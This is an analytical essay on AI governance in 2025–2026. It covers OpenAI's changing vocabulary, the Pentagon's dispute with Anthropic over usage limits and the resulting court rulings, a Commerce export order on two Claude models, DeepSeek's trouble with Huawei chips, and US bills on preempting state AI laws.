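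The AI race is partly real, since countries do compete for chips, researchers and military advantage. But LawAI cites research showing that which country appears to be ahead depends on what counts as "AI research".

### OpenAI's vocabulary

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied how OpenAI's language changed. They compared 424 articles published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025 with 180 of its research publications. They grouped variants of a word, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", into 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. They also used software to cluster phrases with similar meanings, and read the texts that mentioned ethics.

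Of the 424 web articles, 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of the 180 publications (17.2%). Mentions of safety and risk in the web articles rose steeply after 2022.

| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment (making a model do what people intend) | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
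| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Fifty-two research articles on OpenAI's site had the tag "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used a word for ethics in the text. The web article that mentioned ethics most often announced a new chief compliance officer, who had previously been "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber. Two of the three publications that used the word most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

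Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment. They think this favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and affected communities. They also write that the company increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics, but their own counts do not support this. OpenAI's website hardly mentioned ethics in any year, and the highest count came in 2024. The main change was that the website mentioned safety and risk more often.

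The counts are also not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so some of that growth may only reflect more articles. Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem. OpenAI mentioned "safety" about six times as often as "risk" in 2019, but less than twice as often in 2024. This suggests "safety" increasingly meant managing hazards, although the 2019 figure may be high partly because OpenAI had just released a research tool called Safety Gym.

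Word counts can mislead in other ways. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. An article can discuss bias or privacy without using the word "ethics". Because the study covers only one company, it can't show whether OpenAI was unusual. It also doesn't measure whether regulators or the public picked up OpenAI's language.

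### Whose interests the safety frame serves

Critics argue that talk of frontier safety helps the largest developers by directing attention to future catastrophes and away from harms for which companies could be liable now, and by making the people who build the models the leading experts on them. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues, in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, complain that pre-deployment testing took up much of the attention at Bletchley, and wanted more discussion of who controls the technology and who benefits from it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) makes a related charge about vague technical words. Calling discrimination "bias", for example, can make it sound like a technical glitch.

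One reply is that many people who developed the safety frame do not work for these companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, another developer. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The other 15 came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and other organisations. However, the paper credits only three authors with a leading role that included the writing, and two of them worked at OpenAI. Stilgoe and Ó hÉigeartaigh were therefore both partly right.

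The paper's content is a better defence than its author list. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and proposed powers that companies might well dislike, although a large developer can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can. They also wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current AI systems, and meant their proposals to add to that work.

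A second reply is that whether a hazard is real doesn't depend on who names it. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the danger is real even if the company that pointed it out has something to gain. Critics in 2023 often called such risks imaginary, which is harder to defend now that models are far more capable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends thinking ahead about AI as long as people stick to futures they can understand reasonably well from current knowledge. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also take long-term risks seriously but object to building governance around ideas such as superintelligence.

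Neither reply fully answers the claim about productive power. A category can favour large developers even if no author intended it, and a true description of one hazard can crowd out another. But the critics need to show that this crowding out has happened, because a government can test models for weapons risks and enforce discrimination law at the same time, usually through different agencies.

People can also contest what a frame means. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists who wanted AI safety to rest on openness, outside scrutiny and cultural diversity. An earlier letter from the same organisers, with more than 1,800 signatures, had called openness "an antidote not a poison". This version of safety also has commercial supporters, since the paper's authors include employees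 of Meta and Mistral, which publish the weights of many of their models.

### How the view could turn out wrong

If defining the problem decides policy, the definition should come before the decisions it explains. The British taskforce is a small piece of evidence against this view. The government announced the body and its £100 million in April 2023, three months before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce afterwards. The term "frontier AI" may have influenced what the taskforce worked on, but it was not why the government created it.

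On this view, a frame should also limit the people who use it. If an official switches from safety to security to innovation while asking for the same thing each time, the frame only changes how the request is presented. If supporters and opponents of open-weight models can both argue from "safety", the word alone does not settle the question, although it may still settle which arguments count. Better evidence for the view would be a case where a company or ministry gave up a goal because it could not justify that goal in the accepted terms.

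The claim that some options become unthinkable is the hardest to test, because nobody writes down proposals they never thought of. Blumenthal, for example, knew that experts had called for a pause in AI development and said he did not think it would happen. Leach reads this as a belief in inevitability that keeps senators from considering strong laws. But Blumenthal had considered a pause, and his prediction may have rested on a sensible judgement about Congress and the companies. To show that the category limited him, a researcher would need to find that he and his colleagues rejected a pause even when they had the votes and the legal means to impose one.

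## Can a government make a frontier developer comply?

In 2026 the US government tried twice to make Anthropic do something it did not want to do. In February the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its last two limits on military use of Claude, and Anthropic had still not agreed when it returned to court in October. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep two new models away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anyone who thinks governments hold the deciding power has to explain why the same government quickly got its way in June but not in February.

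### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic was an established military supplier when the dispute began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The company had received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the Pentagon already ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Lin found no sign that officials saw this as a security risk at the time.

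In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From December, Amodei and Under Secretary Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei doubted Claude's reliability in weapons and argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

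The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a supplier adding its own limits to those in the law. Michael also told the court that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Anthropic may have thought it was being flexible, but to a commander in the middle of an operation that would look like asking a contractor for permission.

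Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating the same company as both dangerous and indispensable.

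Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label a little over an hour later.

The agencies obeyed almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury removed it within a week, and State Department officials told one another to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS". The president therefore had nearly complete control over which AI models his own departments used, but Anthropic kept its two limits.

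### Two labels and two courts

Most of the formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. On March 9 Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because Hegseth had relied on two laws, each reviewed by a different court.

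| | Label under section 3252, with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders | Label under the 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| **During the case** | Judge suspended it on March 26 | Court refused on April 8 to suspend it |
| **Ruling** | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, by two votes to one, September 25 |
| **Afterwards** | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

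Lin's injunction in March restored the situation as it stood on the morning of February 27. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

The D.C. Circuit was more cautious. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, its April order weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The United States was fighting Iran at the time. But the court agreed to hear the case quickly. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

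On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Much of her reasoning concerned changes in the government's explanation. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk in new versions of the model. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left distrust of the company as its remaining justification.

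Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies, including Commerce and NASA, that had not taken final action.

On September 3 Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defence industry. This was compatible with Lin's ruling, because the label under the 2018 law was still in force. The D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend it, and Lin had no authority over it. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) nevertheless presented the statement as contradicting her. The statement fit less well with remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, after which Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the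 administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining label on September 25. The majority read the law broadly and held that any failure to warn Anthropic in advance had done no harm. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic answered them, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. The majority also accepted that he could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every use of Claude by every contractor.

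In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that this reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to take the case when Morse wrote on November 20.

### Why the judges disagreed

The two courts disagreed about both the law and the facts. Lin thought the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority thought Hegseth excluded the company because it refused a contract term he considered essential, and found no causal link between the exclusion and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety.

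Lin's best evidence is that the Pentagon had long worked under the two restrictions. Nobody there recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth then tied the punishment to the company's attitude, calling the company "woke" and "arrogant", and Michael's memorandum gave the company's hostility in the press as a reason for the higher risk level. Lin also thought the government could have ended the contract quietly if all it wanted was another supplier.

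The majority's explanation also fits the dates. The February 27 deadline was for accepting a contract term, which Anthropic had refused the day before. Because the refusal and the public criticism came in the same statement, it is impossible to tell from the timing which of them caused the label. It would be easier to tell if another developer had refused the same term without commenting publicly, but none is known to have done so.

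In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He agrees with Lin that invoking national security should not end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the maker of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable for software that the military cannot easily inspect. It supports refusing to buy the software, which both courts accept, more clearly than telling contractors to cut all commercial ties with its maker.

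The judges' politics explain only part of the split. Former President Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed both judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, but President George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented. The outside briefs were much more one-sided. Former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic, while Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government that the D.C. Circuit accepted.

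### What the Pentagon got

The Pentagon did not get Claude without Anthropic's limits, but it made considerable progress towards its other aim of ending its dependence on a supplier that set them. The law now lets it exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, unless the full D.C. Circuit decides otherwise.

If Lin is right, the government also wanted to make an example of Anthropic. That may have worked even though she ruled against the designation. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or doubt about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* quotes a source in the contracting industry who described contractors' fear that officials would search their past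 decisions and public positions for reasons to disqualify them. But this is one anonymous source, who spoke in April, before either court had given a final ruling.

Courts limited the penalty's reach much more than they limited the Pentagon's choice of supplier. Government lawyers soon gave up most of Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that they told Lin the section 3252 label would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence, even to write software for a military system.

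Anthropic forecast that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin attributed this to her injunction. If she is right, a court order issued a month into the dispute is one of the main reasons refusing did not cost the company more.

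The six months that Trump and Hegseth allowed for the phase-out show that the government needed the models, as does the email Michael sent on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on its new Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Amodei had talks at the White House that the company called productive. According to news reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model.

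Lin saw these contacts as proof that the government did not really fear sabotage. The evidence is weaker than she suggests, because an agency could sensibly use a model to find holes in its software while refusing to put it in a weapons system, where a failure could kill someone. But Lin had asked the government to explain the contacts, and it submitted no evidence to do so. Either way, the contacts contradicted Trump's statement that "we don't need it, we don't want it" within two months.

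Rival suppliers helped the Pentagon. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and never would be again.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department issued its June 12 order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because it was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards Anthropic had built to stop its models from helping with dangerous tasks. Ten days earlier, Trump had promised developers a voluntary framework in an executive order.

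Commerce lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic gave the government commitments as part of the settlement. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model.

It is harder to judge how much the government gained. A developer whose safeguards have just failed already has its own reasons to repair them, and its customers want it to. If it only committed to repairs it would have made anyway, the government would be one of Dahl's chameleons, which seem influential because their positions match the outcome. The government would have gained real power if the commitments gave officials a say over later releases. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown is better evidence of power, because no company would choose to withdraw its newest products from paying customers for 18 days.

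No court limited the order. Anthropic could have sued, but export law leaves companies few grounds for a challenge, and a lawsuit would have taken time. In the Pentagon dispute, Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. If the company had sued over the export order on June 12 and a judge had moved just as fast, the injunction would have come on June 29, one day before Commerce lifted the order. Negotiating was probably no slower than winning an injunction, and it carried less risk.

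The shutdown may also have put pressure on the government, because American companies lost access to the models too and some presumably complained to Washington. Barnett and Duvall would count that pressure as power whether or not Anthropic intended it.

The order to Anthropic was less useful because foreigners could get similar help from rival developers' models, which may be why officials also approached OpenAI. That approach is some evidence that Commerce was not continuing the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, since it would then have had little reason to contact a competitor that had just signed an agreement with the Pentagon. However, the government has not published its reasons for sending Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request.

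OpenAI had just seen the government cut off foreign customers' access to a competitor's models, so it could fear similar treatment without being threatened. Any limit it then accepted at the government's request could reflect that fear, its own judgement about safety, or a wish to stay on good terms with an important customer. Compliance alone is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered.

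### Why Anthropic obeyed one order and refused the other

The Pentagon wanted a signature, and Commerce wanted Anthropic to stop doing something, which is usually easier for a government to enforce.

The consequences of defiance also differed. Defying Hegseth meant losing one valuable group of customers, while defying Commerce meant risking prison for executives over exports that reached customers all over the world. A company might reasonably give up those customers for a principle but not risk prison for its executives to keep two models on sale.

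The demands also differed in what Anthropic had to give up to comply. The company told Lin's court that dropping the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The June order interrupted its business for less than three weeks and did not require it to help with anything it thought was wrong. Anthropic had been campaigning for more safety regulation, so refusing a safety order would have embarrassed it.

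All these differences favored Commerce, so the two episodes cannot show which mattered most. Commerce might have failed if it had ordered Anthropic to release a model without safeguards. The Pentagon might have succeeded if it had threatened executives with prison. Trump came close to making that threat in his post, but only over the phase-out.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's government, often described as able to tell its companies what to do, had got only part of what it wanted from DeepSeek. After the company released its R1 model that January, Chinese authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. China wants to depend less on American technology, and a leading developer training its next model on Chinese chips would have been a good advertisement for them.

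DeepSeek tried to train on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers at its offices. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept trying to use Huawei's for inference, the less demanding work of running a finished model. The newspaper said these problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed its plan to release its next model, R2, in May, though slow preparation of the training data also contributed. The newspaper's account relied on unnamed sources.

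A week after the report, DeepSeek released an updated model, V3.1, and said that it used a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. So the company was still working towards the government's goal, and the obstacle seems to have been the hardware rather than reluctance to obey. There was no court case or public quarrel. The government also had little reason to insist, because forcing DeepSeek to train on chips that did not work would have deprived China of one of its best developers.

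A ban worked better a month later. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. Some had been planning to buy tens of thousands, and they told their suppliers to stop work. As in the United States, the government found it easier to stop a transaction than to obtain what it wanted. But these companies were large buyers with other supplies, so the ban may not have hurt them much.

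The comparison is uneven because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to change its mind, while Beijing wanted DeepSeek to do something that turned out to be technically difficult. A case in which a Chinese developer openly refused an order on principle would be much more useful, but companies in China have strong reasons not to refuse openly, and the press there has strong reasons not to report a refusal.

### How much three cases can show

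Three cases can disprove a claim that something always or never happens. Anthropic kept its two limits for more than seven months after the deadline, so governments do not always get their way quickly, even when the president takes a personal interest. The June order shows that a government can quickly take a frontier model off the market without going to court first.

They say very little about how often governments succeed. Suppose that governments win nine confrontations out of ten and that the three cases are independent of one another. The chance of seeing exactly one failure is then

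3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243

If governments win only half the time, it is

3 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.375

If the Pentagon's is the only failure among the three cases, the evidence favours the lower success rate by only about 1.5 to 1. But DeepSeek is hard to classify. If its return to Nvidia counts as a second failure, the chance of this result is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.027 under the higher rate and 0.375 under the lower, and the evidence favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. The classification of DeepSeek therefore changes the strength of the evidence about ninefold.

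The cases are also not independent. The American cases involve the same company and the same administration within four months, and the people negotiating in June all knew what had happened in February. Anthropic had learned that it could win in court, and Commerce may have learned to choose an instrument that courts seldom review.

The famous cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears mainly about confrontations that go wrong. When a developer changes its terms after a phone call from an official, no lawsuit follows, and Commerce does not publish its letters. Governments have much more power than the famous cases suggest if this kind of quiet compliance is common, and less if officials often drop a demand after a company explains why it will not agree. Company records obtained by a court or a congressional committee would help show which is true, as the emails between Michael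 and Amodei did for the one dispute in which a judge ordered their disclosure or admitted them as evidence.

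## Does control of the rule-making process change the rules?

Confrontations like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon are rare. Most rules for developers take shape in drafts, meetings and phone calls. On the venue view, whoever controls that process should be able to change the rules. One way to test this is to compare an early draft with the final text, then find out who wanted each change and who could reach the drafters in between.

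Counting successes this way can make a company look more influential than it is. Suppose a company asks for ten changes to a draft and gets six. If the drafters would have made five of those six anyway, asking raised the company's success rate only from 0.5 to 0.6, and Dahl's M is 0.1. Lobbying researchers call the count of successes "preference attainment". In a 2008 article on measuring influence in the EU, Andreas Dür recommended combining it with interviews and a step-by-step account of how the decision came about. For the American rules of 2026, most of that account depends on leaks and press reports with unnamed sources.

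### The executive order of June 2

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. He postponed it that day, saying he did not support "certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump signed a narrower version on June 2.

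According to press reports, the earlier version gave the government 90 days of early access to new models, while the signed order allows up to 30. The administration had also reportedly considered mandatory reviews, but the signed framework is voluntary. The calls could have affected only what changed between May 21 and June 2. If officials had already dropped mandatory reviews by May 21, Sacks and the others did not cause that change.

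Trump may also have agreed with the callers before they rang. He had signed orders to reduce AI regulation in January and December 2025, so they may only have told him that this one went against that aim. If the callers simply convinced him, Barnett and Duvall would not count that as power over him. Access to the president was still unequal, because the callers could reach him just before a signing, while Senator Josh Hawley, who wanted mandatory reviews, had to make his case in public after the order was out.

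The callers did not speak for the whole industry either. A week after the signing, Amodei argued that the order should have gone further and required testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). So only part of the industry got an order closer to its wishes.

The order also determined who makes later decisions, because the director of the National Security Agency chooses the covered models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, list the officials the director must consult, and the head of CAISI, which was already testing models, is not among them. They advise developers to find out which staff will need security clearances for the classified tests. Unlike a large company, a university group or a consumer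 organisation mostly cannot do that.

Influence over the order mattered less than it had seemed to. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department bypassed the voluntary framework and issued an export order to Anthropic.

### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes it as the product of months of negotiation. Obernolte had long wanted preemption, meaning that national law would override state AI laws, but had trouble finding a Democrat who would accept it. Trahan accepted it in return for federal safety rules, and wrote that Mythos had persuaded her they were needed.

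Some of the draft's rules came almost word for word from California's Senate Bill 53. The draft would also have required large developers to hire licensed outside auditors, which neither California nor New York did.

On July 23 Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This is the best American case for comparing a draft with the bill that followed, because the June draft was public and several groups had commented on it.

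The largest change was in preemption. The draft would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. Bullock thought courts would read this broadly, and proposed instead that federal rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting replace state rules on the same subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) preempts state rules on exactly those three subjects, and only where they concern catastrophic risk.

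The sponsors seem to have made a concession, rather than agreed all along to preempt only those laws and worded the draft badly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* mentions a document from Trahan's office that listed what the June draft would override. The list included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophe and would probably survive the July bill.

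It is harder to say who made them do so. Bullock was one critic among many. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Trahan was already open to changes when she spoke to reporters on June 9, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

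The critics also lost something, because the July bill has no expiry date for preemption. Bullock had asked for better whistleblower protection. The bill has no section on whistleblowers, though the sponsors may have planned to deal with this elsewhere.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, also objected, calling the draft's auditing rules "aggressive". The sponsors kept the requirement for licensed auditors but applied it to fewer companies. The draft covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The July bill covers those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, while other large developers need only a yearly check by an unlicensed auditor. Commerce could later raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

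The bill became stricter on two other points. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, instead of 15 days. Bullock had also complained that the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order can last 45 days, and courts cannot review it until Commerce issues a final order, except on constitutional claims. Wilful violations carry up to ten years in prison.

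The same section would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce would gain a fast emergency power but could no longer improvise, as it did with export controls in June.

### Anthropic's two texts

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating frontier developers. In October, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The table compares both texts with the two versions of Obernolte and Trahan's bill.

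| Text | Preemption of state law | Auditors | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great American AI Act**, draft, June 4 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Licensed by CAISI | No clear power, but fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules |
| **Anthropic's framework**, June 10 | Only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals, and only on the subjects it covers | Independent evaluators, with licensing and random assignment as ideas to explore | Several options, including fines and bans, with or without a court's approval |
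| **FRONTIER Act**, July 23 | Rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, with no expiry date | Licensed by Commerce for the largest developers | Commerce can suspend a model before a court reviews the order |
| **Anthropic's draft bill**, published October 16 | The same three subjects, plus state action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Commerce must persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |

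The October draft angered safety advocates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said it had made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that a court deciding whether to block a model would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but Calvin objected that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim also found improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and automated AI research.

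*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see what the June framework could look like as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices, and that this text left out some of what the company wanted. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

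The October draft is not a neutral translation of the framework. Of the framework's options for blocking models, it uses one of those that restrict the government most, and it drops the licensing of evaluators. Hashim thinks that Anthropic, which the executive branch had targeted, was protecting itself. That is plausible, and others shared this fear, since Obernolte and Trahan had also written limits on improvised orders into their bill.

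Mowshowitz replied that a draft circulated so late in the year anchors the negotiations, whatever else its author would like. Under the venue view, whoever writes the first text has this advantage. Here, though, lawmakers already had the FRONTIER Act, a stronger text, to compare it with. Publicity also mattered. The draft had circulated in a few offices without any known objection, but within days of the leak Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it.

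*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation that went well beyond the October draft. They include outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The backlash may have pushed Anthropic towards this position, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, and Cimino had said that the company was still working out whether and how to turn the newer ideas into legal language.

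### Preemption as a fight over venue

An argument about preemption is partly an argument about which legislature a company would rather face. Suppose that five states each have a 20% chance of passing a strict AI law and Congress has a 30% chance, all independently of one another. The chance that at least one of the six passes a strict law is

1 − 0.8⁵ × 0.7 = 0.77

If federal law preempts the states, only the 30% chance in Congress remains. A developer that sells one model nationwide may have to follow the strictest state law everywhere, so preemption can help it a lot even if Congress is no friendlier than the average state. The numbers are invented, and the real gap is smaller because states copy one another.

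DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors arguing that AI risks do not stop at state lines and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. Bullock adds that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to write and enforce complicated technical rules. He does not think Illinois, for example, could run a demanding auditing programme for companies based elsewhere.

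Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the June draft would turn the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. A state can respond to a new harm while Congress is deadlocked, but not if federal law preempts state law on the subject. This objection is weaker if a federal agency can update the rules, as Commerce could under the FRONTIER Act, and stronger if only Congress can, as under Anthropic's draft.

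Supporters of preemption have had more success in the White House than in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). President Trump has kept urging Congress to override the states. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to do so without a "rigorous" federal law.

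OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for specifying preemption much more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors the new rules would depend on. The order in which a company works out its ideas matters because Congress could easily pass the detailed part first and leave the rest for later.

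State legislatures are not always hostile to developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest bills that match what companies already do became law. Company practice therefore reached federal drafts through California. Legislators may have copied it because companies lobbied for it or because it was the only tested model available. The similarity of the texts is consistent with both explanations.

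### Campaign money and the November election

AI companies and investors also tried to influence who was elected to the legislatures. Leading the Future, a group of political committees whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national policy instead of separate state rules. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that Carson helps lead and that supports AI safeguards. These are early figures, and spending continued until November.

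Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3 and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. It also judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

These results are a poor measure of the effect of the money. Campaign groups often support candidates who would win anyway, and a national swing can defeat a well-funded candidate. Money can also influence legislation without winning a seat, if a legislator drops a bill for fear of a hostile campaign. To find that effect, a researcher would have to compare what legislators proposed before and after such a campaign in a neighbouring district.

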